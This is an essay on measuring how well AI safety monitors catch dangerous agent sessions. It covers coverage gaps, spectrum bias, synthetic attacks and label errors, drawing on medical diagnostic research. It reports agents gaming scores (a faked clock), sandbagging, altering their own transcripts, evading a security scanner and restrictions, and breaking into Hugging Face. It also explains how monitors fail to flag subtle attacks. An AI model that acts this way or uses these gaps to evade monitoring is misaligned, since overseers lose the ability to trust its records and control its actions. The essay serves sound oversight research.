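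People outside the company can also supply a list of incidents that does not depend on its monitors or employees. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* describes two researchers who searched the internet for signs of unauthorised agent activity. On a German site for programmers, they found more than 15,000 edits by agents that were sharing ways to cheat on tasks and get around restrictions. The researchers attributed the agents to OpenAI on circumstantial evidence. About half the accounts had names suggesting a connection, and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. OpenAI had known of the incident for weeks before the findings became public, but The Next Web reports that no automated monitoring had caught it.

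One such incident disproves a claim that nothing goes unnoticed, but it is not enough to estimate a monitor's sensitivity. To do that, one would need to know whether a monitor had read the agents' sessions without flagging them or had never received them.

### Sessions that no monitor reads

Every measure so far describes sessions that the monitor has read. A session it never receives is neither flagged nor cleared, so it does not appear in the table at all. Coverage is the share of sessions that a monitor reads, and the share of all dangerous sessions that a developer catches is

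overall sensitivity = share of dangerous sessions that the monitor reads × sensitivity on those sessions

Outside evaluators of OpenAI's monitoring system estimated that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from the company's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, as was 99.2% of traffic from its internal Codex coding agents (Constantin, 2026, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*). If dangerous sessions were spread evenly over the traffic, a monitor with 80% sensitivity would catch 60% of them at 75% coverage and 79% at 99.2% coverage.

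Dangerous sessions may not be spread evenly between the sessions the monitor reads and those it doesn't. In March, OpenAI said that the internal coding traffic outside its monitoring came mainly from bespoke or local setups, and agents in such setups may have unusual access or few other safeguards. If the unread 0.8% of sessions contained half of the dangerous ones, a monitor that caught 80% of the dangerous sessions it read would catch only 40% of them overall. A random sample of unflagged sessions would not reveal this if the developer drew it from the monitor's own logs. To include unread sessions, the developer has to draw the sample from an independent record of everything the agents ran, such as billing or computing logs.

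The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how serious a gap in coverage can be. The agents responsible were running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI, and the company's monitor did not cover that evaluation. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident, which says that the monitor the company has since deployed would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. Henry takes this as a case for monitoring, since the method was not in use and so did not fail.

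OpenAI may well be right about what its monitor would have caught. But a sensitivity calculated from the sessions the monitor read would have been the same whether or not the break-in had happened, because the roughly 1,300 session records the agents left would count as neither catches nor misses.

Even a session that the monitor reads may include actions missing from the transcript. METR's investigators found that agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts and had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. All the changes the investigators found were small, but they could not rule out more skilful ones. A human reading an altered transcript has no better chance than the monitor of seeing what the agent removed, so even people who read every session in a random sample would count such a session as harmless.

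## Do constructed test cases show how a monitor will do on real ones?

Developers often measure a monitor's sensitivity on synthetic attacks because missed sessions are so hard to find, and they may have little else to test it on. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents processed tens of millions of records in five months and placed no real conversation at its highest severity level, which covers conduct such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations reached the moderate level, many because OpenAI's staff had deliberately provoked the behaviour. The count at the highest level would also have been zero if real scheming had occurred and the monitor had missed all of it.

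A sensitivity measured on constructed sessions applies to real ones only if the two are about equally hard to recognise. Medical researchers have studied the effect of a difference in difficulty for almost fifty years.

### Spectrum bias

Doctors long treated sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of a test. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* attributes this assumption to Ledley and Lusted, who thought the two figures depended on the disease but not the population. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* still describes them as "inherently stable" for practical purposes and leaves the exceptions to more advanced texts.

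In 1978 David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein tried to explain why so many promising tests had disappointed doctors in practice. According to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, they observed that a test's sensitivity and specificity could differ between groups of patients, depending for instance on the severity and location of the disease. These differences are called spectrum effects. Spectrum bias is the error of measuring a test's accuracy on one mix of patients and applying the result to another.

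The same thing can happen with a monitor. Suppose that the 80% sensitivity and 1% false-positive rate in the running example are averages over these kinds of session:

| Kind of session | How common | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and blatant | 75% of dangerous sessions | 95% |
| Dangerous but subtle | 25% of dangerous sessions | 35% |
| Harmless and routine | 90% of harmless sessions | 0.1% |
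| Harmless but suspicious-looking | 10% of harmless sessions | 9.1% |

A harmless session might look suspicious because an agent deletes files or probes a security system with permission. If the developer tests the monitor only on blatant attacks and routine work, the developer will measure a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99.9%. Those figures predict 5 misses and about 1,000 false alarms per million sessions, with a precision of 8.7%. In use, the monitor will produce 20 misses and 9,999 false alarms per million sessions, with a precision of 0.8%, even though every label in the test was correct and the monitor has not changed.

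### How much clear cases inflate the results

Medical researchers call this kind of test a case-control study. They recruit patients who are known to have a disease and, separately, controls who are not ill. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy", which inflates both sensitivity and specificity. Such studies leave out people whose diagnosis is in doubt, who most need a test. For this reason, *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe* judged all 57 case-control studies it reviewed to have a high risk of bias in their choice of patients.

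Lijmer and colleagues measured the inflation in 1999 by comparing designs across 184 studies of diagnostic tests. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines both error rates in one number:

diagnostic odds ratio = (sensitivity / miss rate) / (false-positive rate / specificity)

Case-control studies gave ratios three times as high as studies of ordinary clinical populations, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 4.5.

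The monitor in the running example has a diagnostic odds ratio of (0.80 / 0.20) / (0.01 / 0.99), or 396. Threefold inflation would make this 1,188. If all the inflation were in sensitivity, the monitor would appear to catch 92% of dangerous sessions, so the developer would expect 8 misses per million sessions when the true number is 20. If it were all in specificity, the false-positive rate would appear to be 0.34%, and the developer would expect a third as many false alarms as it actually gets.

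Rutjes and colleagues (2006) made a similar comparison with 487 studies. Those that compared severe cases with healthy controls had diagnostic odds ratios 4.9 times as high, but the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so the data are compatible with both no inflation and a very large amount.

Two recent reviews found no inflation. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (2026) combined nine studies, and the results hardly changed when it excluded the four whose controls were not suspected of having the disease. The remaining five gave a sensitivity of 80%, but the interval ran from 59% to 92%, so a fair amount of bias could have gone undetected. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* (2026) reviewed AI programs for detecting dying bone in hip images. The programs did better in the four studies whose controls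 had other diseases (95% sensitivity and 96% specificity) than in the eight with healthy controls (89% and 93%). Because the two groups of studies tested different programs on different images, this suggests that other differences between studies can outweigh the effect of the controls, not that sick controls are easier to tell apart from patients.

On average, clear cases make a test look better than it is, but the size of the effect in any one study is unpredictable, so a developer can't correct for spectrum bias by dividing its test result by three.

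### Why sensitivity and specificity move with the base rate

In practice, sensitivity and specificity often change with the base rate, although neither depends on it arithmetically. Leeflang and colleagues (2013) examined 416 studies from 23 medical reviews. Within a review, sensitivity or specificity differed by up to 40 percentage points between the studies with the lowest and highest prevalence. The link with prevalence was statistically significant in 8 of the 23 reviews. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, while sensitivity did not change in a consistent direction.

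A test's sensitivity and specificity can change with the number of cases, because whatever changes the number usually changes the mix of cases too. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* shows this with a simulation in which people differ in some continuous trait, such as blood sugar, and count as ill above a fixed cutoff. If the population's average falls, fewer people are ill. Those who are still ill are mostly just above the cutoff, where a test easily misses them, so sensitivity falls. Healthy people are now further below the cutoff, so specificity rises. Sensitivity and specificity each varied by about 30% in the simulation.

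Referral has a similar effect. Family doctors send patients to hospital when they suspect a disease, so hospitals see a higher proportion of sick people, and their healthy patients also tend to have symptoms that resemble the disease. This fits Leeflang's finding that specificity is lower where prevalence is higher. Like the hospital, the second stage of a monitoring system reads only flagged sessions, so more of them are dangerous and the harmless ones tend to look dangerous.

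Training could shift the mix in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose the developer in the running example trains its agents to behave better, which eliminates 70 of the 75 blatant dangerous sessions but none of the 25 subtle ones. The monitor still catches 95% of blatant sessions and 35% of subtle ones, so it catches 13 or 14 of the remaining 30. Its sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 45%. Dangerous sessions have fallen by 70%, but confirmed catches have fallen by 83%. If the developer assumes that sensitivity is still 80%, it will estimate that about 17 dangerous sessions remain per million, when there are 30.

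### What synthetic attacks can establish

One advantage of synthetic attacks is that testers know which sessions are dangerous, because they made them so. They can also make thousands of attacks, and can include conduct that has never happened but that a monitor would have to catch the first time. Medical researchers sometimes have to make the same compromise. In an abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (2016), Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues explain that they used a case-control design to study hearing tests at school entry because so few children had the condition. They knew the risk of spectrum bias, and point out that such a design cannot estimate precision directly. This is because the researchers decide how many cases the study includes.

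Only the dangerous half of a monitor's test has to be synthetic. A random sample of ordinary use supplies the harmless half, with suspicious-looking sessions in their natural proportion. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* supports drawing test cases from a real population. Its simulations took both cases and controls from one group of patients with a suspected clot in a deep vein. Averaged over 100 samples, the results were close to those for the whole group. The problem with case-control studies is thus where the cases come from, rather than the separate sampling of the two groups.

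Testing on more synthetic attacks reduces only the chance error in a sensitivity estimate. If a monitor catches 80% of 1,000 attacks, the 95% confidence interval is about 2.5 percentage points either side. With 10,000 attacks, it is 0.8 points. Both intervals would be far above the monitor's real sensitivity if it caught only 45% of the dangerous sessions the developer's agents now produce.

The choice of test attacks can affect the result more than most differences between monitors would. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested a single monitor that OpenAI had formerly used. Its measured miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 23%, depending on how they generated the attacks. If 100 in every million sessions were dangerous, the monitor would miss, on average, 1 dangerous session in two million at the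 lowest rate and 46 at the highest.

Griffin and colleagues conclude that a miss rate measured on synthetic attacks is not evidence about real use without a separate argument that the attacks fairly represent real behaviour. One such argument is that the attacks are at least as hard to detect as anything the monitor will meet, which would make the measured miss rate an upper limit on the real one. If the attacks are easier to detect, the measured rate is a lower limit. A developer who doesn't know which case applies can't use the rate as either limit. Griffin and colleagues consider it an open problem to make such an argument convincingly.

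A synthetic session can also contain visible traces of how the testers made it, and these can change the monitor's verdict. A monitor that responds to these traces would do better in tests than in use, since real sessions don't contain them.

### AutoMonitor-Bench

The same difficulties apply to public benchmarks. *AutoMonitor-Bench* contains 3,010 cases in 1,505 pairs, and each pair has one bad and one benign response to the same kind of task.

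| Kind of misbehaviour | Cases | Bad response | Benign response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations | 1,172 | Gives harmful help or writes insecure code | Answers safely or writes secure code |
| Sycophancy and bias | 962 | Follows a misleading hint to a wrong answer | Reaches the correct answer |
| Specification gaming | 876 | Exploits a loophole to appear successful | Does the task as intended |

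Each pair contains a bad and a benign response to the same task, so a monitor has to judge what the AI did. If all the bad cases were about hacking and all the benign ones about cooking, it could score well just by recognising the topic.

The researchers tested 22 language models as monitors, most of which cost less than $10 per million output tokens. Miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between the two rates was −0.54). For example, GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed relatively few bad cases but raised somewhat more false alarms than models such as gpt-oss-120b, which rarely flagged anything benign. This trade-off explains only part of the variation, because some monitors were worse than others on both measures.

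The results also depended on the kind of misbehaviour. Monitors missed safety violations least often. They missed many cases of sycophancy but raised few false alarms about it, probably because a hint's influence is spread across a whole line of reasoning and isn't clear from any single sentence. Requiring monitors to quote their evidence made them miss fewer safety violations but sharply increased false alarms. It did little to help them detect sycophancy.

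A single average over the 3,010 cases therefore depends on the proportions the researchers chose, which were 39% safety violations, 32% sycophancy and 29% specification gaming. Those proportions reflect which cases were available, and there is no reason to expect the same ones in an agent's real work.

The benchmark also includes only clear cases. A response counted as specification gaming only if two experts agreed that it was. For sycophancy, the researchers kept a case only if the same model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the suggested wrong answer with it. They chose clear cases because it is often impossible to tell whether a model gamed a task or merely failed at it. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it excludes the ambiguous cases that a monitor in use also has to judge.

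A training experiment shows that a monitor can do well on one kind of case and badly on another. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to recognise insecure code. Its miss rate on new examples of insecure code fell from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms, but it missed 86% of specification gaming in coding tasks. After training on a mixed set of 153,581 examples, the model still missed 70% of specification gaming, compared with 49% before any training. A developer that tested the monitor only on the kind of examples used in training would have seen the improvement but not the high miss rate on specification gaming.

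### Fixed examples and fresh output

Most tests use a fixed collection of sessions, which makes results easy to repeat and compare. But the AI that a monitor watches keeps changing. The METR records in Hall and Thompson's retest, for instance, were at least a year old, and newer agents may misbehave in ways that are harder to see.

Fixed examples are especially misleading when a model monitors itself. Models rate an action more favourably if the conversation presents it as their own. In code review, they approve insecure code more often when they appear to have written it in an earlier turn. A test on examples from another source can miss this bias entirely. In one experiment, a monitor's AUROC was 0.99 on fixed examples but fell to 0.89 when a model judged its own fresh output. In the running example, such a fall would raise the average number of harmless sessions that score higher than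 a dangerous one from about 10,000 to about 110,000.

An offline monitor that receives the record as a document in a new conversation may be less prone to this bias than one that continues the agent's own conversation. A developer can check this by testing the monitor on fresh sessions in the format it will read in use.

### Recorded incidents

Real incidents avoid some of these problems because nobody designed them to be caught. They can also reveal behaviour that testers had not thought to test. OpenAI describes an agent that got around a security scanner through steps that could each look acceptable on their own. After incidents like this, the company paused internal use of the model, and it now builds tests from incidents it has observed.

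When OpenAI ran its current monitoring system on recorded incidents, the system rated 79.6% of them urgent and caught 91.4% at its widest setting. The smallest number of incidents that could produce both percentages is 93, with 74 rated urgent and 85 caught at the widest setting. If there were 93, the 95% confidence interval is about 70% to 87% for the urgent ratings and 84% to 96% for the widest setting. These intervals are wide, but much narrower than the one from Anthropic's test on three incidents, where catching two is compatible with any sensitivity from 9% to 99%.

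The two OpenAI figures differ because about 12% of the incidents received a flag but not an urgent one. How useful those flags are depends on whether anyone looks at them in time and on how many harmless sessions the widest setting also flags, since a monitor that flagged everything would catch 100% of the incidents.

These intervals treat the incidents as a random sample of all dangerous sessions, but the incidents on record are the ones somebody noticed. This can distort the result in either direction:

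- If employees noticed most of them, conspicuous conduct is probably overrepresented, as with employees' reports in general. In the running example, a set of incidents that was 90% blatant would give a sensitivity of 89%, not 80%.
- If an earlier version of the monitor found them, a new version that works in a similar way will probably catch them too, and the test will mostly measure how alike the two versions are.
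- If they came to light because they got past the monitor and did damage, they are harder than average, and the result may be too low.

Developers also learn from incidents, which makes those incidents weaker tests. Once staff have rewritten the monitor's instructions to catch an incident, catching it again is little evidence that the monitor will catch the next one. An incident tests a monitor most fairly before anyone has adjusted the monitor in response. Developers can still use the incident later to check that an update has not broken something, as programmers keep a test for every bug they have fixed.

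The intervals are also too narrow if many of the incidents have a common cause, such as one model repeatedly exploiting the same weakness.

### Finding failures and ranking monitors

People usually defend imperfect tests by saying that they can reveal failures and show which of two monitors is better, even if they can't measure sensitivity in use. The first claim is right, because a monitor that misses a blatant synthetic attack has a defect no matter how common such attacks are. A miss can also reveal a broken connection, such as the one Zhang and colleagues found between the AI judge's notes and the gate that was supposed to act on them. Catching an attack is weaker evidence, since the attack may have been easier to catch than a real one.

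Ranking two monitors is also easier than measuring how sensitive each one is. When both are run on the same sessions, only the sessions on which they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose that, of 1,000 attacks, the first monitor catches 40 that the second misses, and the second catches 20 that the first misses. The first monitor's sensitivity is 2 percentage points higher, a difference smaller than the margin of error on either figure alone. But if the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 only about 1% of the time.

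The ranking carries over to real use only if the monitor that does better in the test is also better on the mix of cases that occur in real use. For example, a monitor B could have the same false-positive rate as the monitor in the running example, here called A, but catch a smaller share of blatant sessions and a larger share of subtle ones.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant sessions caught | 95% | 85% |
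| Subtle sessions caught | 35% | 60% |
| Sensitivity if 90% are blatant | 89% | 82.5% |
| Sensitivity if 75% are blatant | 80% | 78.8% |
| Sensitivity if 50% are blatant | 65% | 72.5% |

Monitor A is better when more than 71% of dangerous sessions are blatant. A developer that tests on mostly blatant attacks will choose A, which is the wrong choice if its agents' misconduct is mostly subtle. A real reversal of this kind occurred with Qwen3-4B, whose trained version was better than the original at detecting insecure code but worse at detecting specification gaming.

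Testing each kind of attack separately makes the ranking of the monitors less dependent on the mix. If B had been better on both blatant and subtle sessions, it would have been better on any mix of them. When neither monitor is better on both, the developer knows that the choice depends on the mix. The developer can also put limits on each monitor's sensitivity without knowing the mix, because A must catch between 35% and 95% of the attacks in any mix of the two kinds, and B between 60% and 85%. These limits assume that every real case belongs to a kind the testers included, and that real cases of each kind are as easy to detect as the constructed ones.

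## What if the labels taken as the truth are wrong?

Testers usually get their reference labels from a person or another model, and both make mistakes. When dangerous sessions are rare, even a tiny error rate in the labels can make a good monitor look useless. Label errors can also make a poor monitor look excellent if it makes the same mistakes.

### A few wrong labels in a million

Suppose expert reviewers read all one million sessions in the running example. They recognise all 100 dangerous ones, but wrongly call 1 in 1,000 of the harmless ones dangerous. Their labels are 99.9% accurate, but about 1,000 of the roughly 1,100 sessions they label dangerous are harmless.

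The monitor flags 80 of the 100 truly dangerous sessions. If its mistakes have nothing to do with the reviewers' mistakes, it also flags 1% of the 1,000 mislabelled sessions, or 10. Its sensitivity therefore appears to be 90/1,100, or about 8%, when it is really 80%. In general,

apparent sensitivity = w × sensitivity + (1 − w) × false-positive rate

where w is the share of the reviewers' "dangerous" labels that are correct. Here w is 9%, so even a perfect monitor would appear to catch only 9% of dangerous sessions.

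| Harmless sessions that reviewers call dangerous | Total labelled dangerous | Monitor's apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 110 | 72.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 40.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,100 | 8.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,099 | 1.8% |

The monitor's apparent specificity stays at 99%, because 1,000 wrong labels are too few to change it among 999,900 harmless sessions. The same reviewers would also have almost no effect on the results from a test set that was half dangerous, because they would probably mislabel none of its 500 harmless sessions. The problem is worst in random samples of real use, which are otherwise the best protection against verification bias and spectrum bias.

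Missing dangerous sessions distorts the estimate less if the reviewers miss them at random. If they missed 20 of the 100 and made no other mistakes, the monitor would catch about 64 of the 80 they found, which is still 80%.

Scattered errors like these are at least easy to discover, because they lower the agreement between reviewers. Two reviewers who each independently mislabelled 1 in 1,000 harmless sessions would have a kappa of only 0.09.

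### When the monitor makes the same mistakes

Now suppose the monitor flags all 1,000 of the harmless sessions that the reviewers mislabel, perhaps because both classify authorised security testing as an attack. It then flags 1,080 of the 1,100 sessions the reviewers label dangerous. Its apparent sensitivity is 98% and its apparent precision is 10.7%, but its true precision is 0.8%. The reviewers' error rate hasn't changed, but the monitor's apparent sensitivity has risen from 8% to 98% because it now makes the same mistakes as the reviewers.

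The monitor's sensitivity is also overestimated when reviewers miss the same dangerous sessions as the monitor. If there are 100 dangerous sessions and both miss the same 20, the reviewers label only 80 as dangerous. The monitor has flagged all 80, so its sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is actually 80%.

A monitor and its reference standard are especially likely to make the same mistakes when both are language models. Anthropic uses a language model as the reference standard in its work on self-assessment, a method for detecting misuse of Claude by its users. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then assesses whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude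 refused. This takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment with Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The stronger classifier was a model working from written instructions.

These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they equal sensitivity only if its labels are right. If half of the conversations the classifier flagged were actually harmless, self-assessment would score 78% whether it flagged all of the harmful ones and 56% of the harmless ones, or the reverse. If instead all the classifier's flags were right but it missed a fifth of harmful conversations, the true sensitivity of self-assessment could be anywhere from 62%, if it missed everything the classifier missed,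 to 82%, if it caught everything the classifier missed.

There is some reason to expect Claude and the labels to miss the same cases. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), Claude learned self-assessment from examples written by a more capable teacher model, Claude Mythos Preview. A second stage of training rewarded Claude partly for giving priorities close to the teacher's. One weakness the report identifies is that Claude will inherit the teacher's blind spots. If the teacher also supplied the labels for the test, the 78% would mainly measure how well Claude had learned to imitate it.

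The same report gives results for four sizes of model. At a 1% false-positive rate, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%. Larger models probably do recognise more harm, but they may also reproduce more of a strong classifier's mistakes. Either would increase their agreement with the classifier's labels.

Errors in the classifier's labels can also make self-assessment look less accurate than it is. Zhang and colleagues at Anthropic report that since June self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. If the reference classifier had also missed that misuse, a test against its labels would have counted those cases as false positives. To find out how often each model is right, people would have to read a random sample of the conversations on which the two models disagree, and another of those on which they agree.

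### METR's labelled records

METR was using language models to monitor its own evaluations but had no trustworthy labels to test the monitors on, so it built a dataset called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts). Hall and Thompson later used MALT for their retest. It contains 10,919 records of 21 models working on software and research tasks, but people reviewed only a quarter of the records.

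| Records | Number | Did people review them? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect behaviour that arose unprompted | 171 | Yes |
| Suspect behaviour that METR told the model to produce | 1,505 | Yes |
| Benign | 1,014 | Yes |
| Presumed benign | 8,229 | No |

Based on the reviewed records, METR expects about 6% of the labels in the last row to be wrong. That would mean about 490 mislabelled records with suspect behaviour, nearly three times the 171 unprompted cases it found and labelled. Much of this behaviour may be mild, since the labels cover conduct such as giving up early or writing an answer directly into the code.

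Those errors would make any estimate of a low false-positive rate badly wrong. A perfect monitor would flag all 490, so a tester who trusted the labels would conclude that it wrongly flags 6% of benign records. METR therefore reports results only on the records that people reviewed. But the 1,014 reviewed benign records are too few to measure the low false-positive rates that a monitor needs when the dangerous behaviour is rare. By the rule of three, a monitor that raised no false alarms on them could still have a false-positive rate of 0.3%, or about 3,000 false alarms per million sessions.

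METR found its unprompted cases by looking for unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and using some automated classification by models. People then checked every case of reward hacking before including it, so those labels are probably good. But an agent that cheats without using any of the search words, or in a way that models don't recognise, is less likely to be in the dataset. A monitor that relies on the same clues will therefore do better on MALT than it would on all the cheating that took place.

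METR also searched for sandbagging and found no severe cases, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce them. The model's reasoning often mentioned the instruction, which would have revealed which records contained sandbagging. METR therefore had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite phrases such as "since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" as "I want to sabotage this task". It edited the ordinary records in the same way, so that traces of editing would not identify the instructed ones. It found no faulty edits in 100 records, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 3%.

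### Why intent is hard to label

Some misconduct is visible in the agent's actions. In one MALT record, an agent had to make some code run faster. It replaced the computer's clock with one that ran a thousand times too slowly, so that the scoring program would measure a shorter time. OpenAI's o4-mini, acting as the monitor, gave this record a suspicion score of zero and reported no attempt to cheat. Reading the code is enough to see that the monitor was wrong.

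Sandbagging is different because it depends on why the agent failed. In another MALT record, an agent had used about half of its text allowance when it gave up on a task that people and other models had completed. It might have been holding back, or it might have run out of ideas. METR warns that models can act in ways that fit several of its sandbagging labels for entirely benign reasons.

Security flaws raise the same difficulty. Suppose an agent writes code that lets outsiders read a customer database. If the agent writes in its reasoning that the flaw will be useful later, reviewers will call the session sabotage. If it doesn't mention the flaw, the same code could be sabotage or an ordinary bug, and adding reviewers or giving them more time will not settle which it is.

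The hardest test cases have the least certain labels. A tester who wants a synthetic attack to get past the monitor will start by removing any stated bad intention from the agent's reasoning. If the monitor then passes the session, it may have missed a real attack, or the tester may have removed the only evidence that the session was dangerous.

One option is to label consequences instead of motives, because reviewers can agree much more easily on whether an agent disabled a log than on whether it meant to deceive anyone. But an agent can disable a log by accident, and a failed attempt at sabotage may have no consequences. METR considered counting only successful misconduct, but for many behaviours it was unclear what would count as success, and METR also wanted to catch agents that try to sandbag before they are good at it.

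Reviewers can also disagree about what the label means. Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked six models to classify users' questions as safe, unsafe or "dual use", meaning that the answer could serve good or bad ends. Each model classified at most about 7% of the questions about violence and similar harms as safe. For questions about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, that share ranged from 13% for Gemma to 81% for Llama. According to its own explanation, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated many answers to these questions "unsafe" because a language model should not give such advice. This is a disagreement about policy, so a developer has to settle it in the written definition before anyone applies the label.

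### Reviewers who see the monitor's verdict

Incorporation bias arises when the monitor's verdict becomes part of the reference standard. The labelling rule can cause this directly, for instance if the developer counts a session as dangerous whenever both the monitor and one reviewer say it is. It happens less visibly when reviewers see the monitor's score or explanation and defer to it when unsure.

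Suppose the reviewers in the running example read the monitor's explanation with each flagged session, and it persuades them to confirm 5% of the false alarms as dangerous. They then confirm 500 harmless sessions along with the 80 dangerous ones, and the monitor's precision appears to be 5.8% when it is 0.8%. Suppose they also read the unflagged sessions, but overlook 10 of the 20 misses because they know the monitor cleared them. The monitor's sensitivity then appears to be 580/590, or 98%, when it is 80%.

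In mammography, for comparison, radiologists who find a breast cancer can go back to the woman's earlier X-ray and check whether the cancer was already visible. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) notes that estimates of the share of cancers radiologists had missed range from 10% to 35%, and depend on whether the person checking the old image knows about the later diagnosis.

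The remedy is blind review, in which the developer removes the monitor's scores and explanations and shuffles flagged sessions together with unflagged ones. The reviewers also should not receive a summary written by the monitor or a similar model, because it will leave out whatever that model missed.

A monitor's explanation can direct a reviewer to the one suspicious command in a very long record, and blinding removes that help. A developer can keep some of the benefit by having reviewers record a blind verdict first, then showing them the explanation and letting them revise their verdict. The revised verdict may be more accurate, but only the blind one is a label independent of the monitor.

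### People miss rare things

Blind reviewers still have to stay alert while reading thousands of harmless sessions. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner used a simulated baggage check to test how well people do this. People missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner, and they need stronger evidence before they say yes. This makes sense in everyday life, where an unlikely explanation is usually wrong, but it is dangerous when the purpose of the search is to find a rare target.

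Evans and colleagues found the same pattern among experts at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without into the regular caseload of a hospital's 14 screening radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

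The two settings differed both in how common cancer was and in what the radiologists knew, since they were aware that the later session was an experiment. But they would presumably take more care over patients who seemed real, and they missed more cancers in those patients.

People miss rare kinds of target more often, even when targets in general are fairly common. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players inspect luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

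The effect on reviewers of AI sessions could be larger or smaller, because reading an AI's record differs from scanning an image. If it were similar, it would distort estimates of a monitor's sensitivity. In the running example, 0.8% of flagged sessions are dangerous, compared with 0.002% of unflagged ones. Suppose reviewers recognise 70% of the dangerous sessions among the flagged and 27% among the unflagged. If they read every session, they would find 56 of the 80 dangerous sessions the monitor caught and about 5 of the 20 it missed, and would calculate a sensitivity of 91% instead of the true 80%. If they overlooked the same share of both groups, the errors would cancel and the estimate would be right.

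A model that reads each session in a new conversation has no memory of earlier ones, so it should not become less vigilant in this way. It can still flag too few sessions, for instance if its instructions say that dangerous ones are extremely rare.

### Planting known cases

The study by Evans and colleagues also suggests a way to check reviewers. A developer can slip sessions it knows to be dangerous into the reviewers' ordinary work and count how many they catch. If they catch 70% of the planted sessions and confirm 56 real dangerous sessions among the monitor's flags, the flags contain about 56/0.7, or 80, real ones.

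That correction is rough unless the developer plants many sessions. For the radiologists, 15 misses out of 50 give a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate of 19% to 44%. Each radiologist saw only about eight of the 100 planted cases, which is far too few to assess anyone individually. The correction also assumes that the planted sessions are as hard to recognise as the real ones. Testing monitors with synthetic attacks relies on the same assumption.

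Airports already do this routinely with a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of guns or explosives to X-rays of real luggage (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). When screeners spot one, the system notifies them that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

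Planted cases may improve the search as well as measure it. In experiments by Becker and colleagues, students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only a tenth of the ordinary trials contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that all contained a T, and showed students afterwards where it was, the students also found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. A second experiment had two possible targets, T and O, and the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. If a developer plants mostly one kind of attack, reviewers may therefore get better at finding that kind, and the developer would overestimate how well they find others.

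Other evidence for the improvement is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only bursts of common targets with feedback helped people find rare ones, but these bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen each image. When reviewers' verdicts serve as labels, more false alarms are a serious drawback, because an increase from 1 wrong label in 10,000 harmless sessions to 1 in 1,000 lowers the monitor's apparent sensitivity from 40.5% to 8.2%.

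### Panels and composite standards

An expert panel reduces scattered errors by having several people label each session. Suppose three reviewers each recognise every dangerous session but mislabel 1 in 1,000 harmless ones as dangerous. If their errors are independent and the majority decides, only about 3 harmless sessions in a million get the wrong label. The monitor's apparent sensitivity is then 78%, close to the true 80%.

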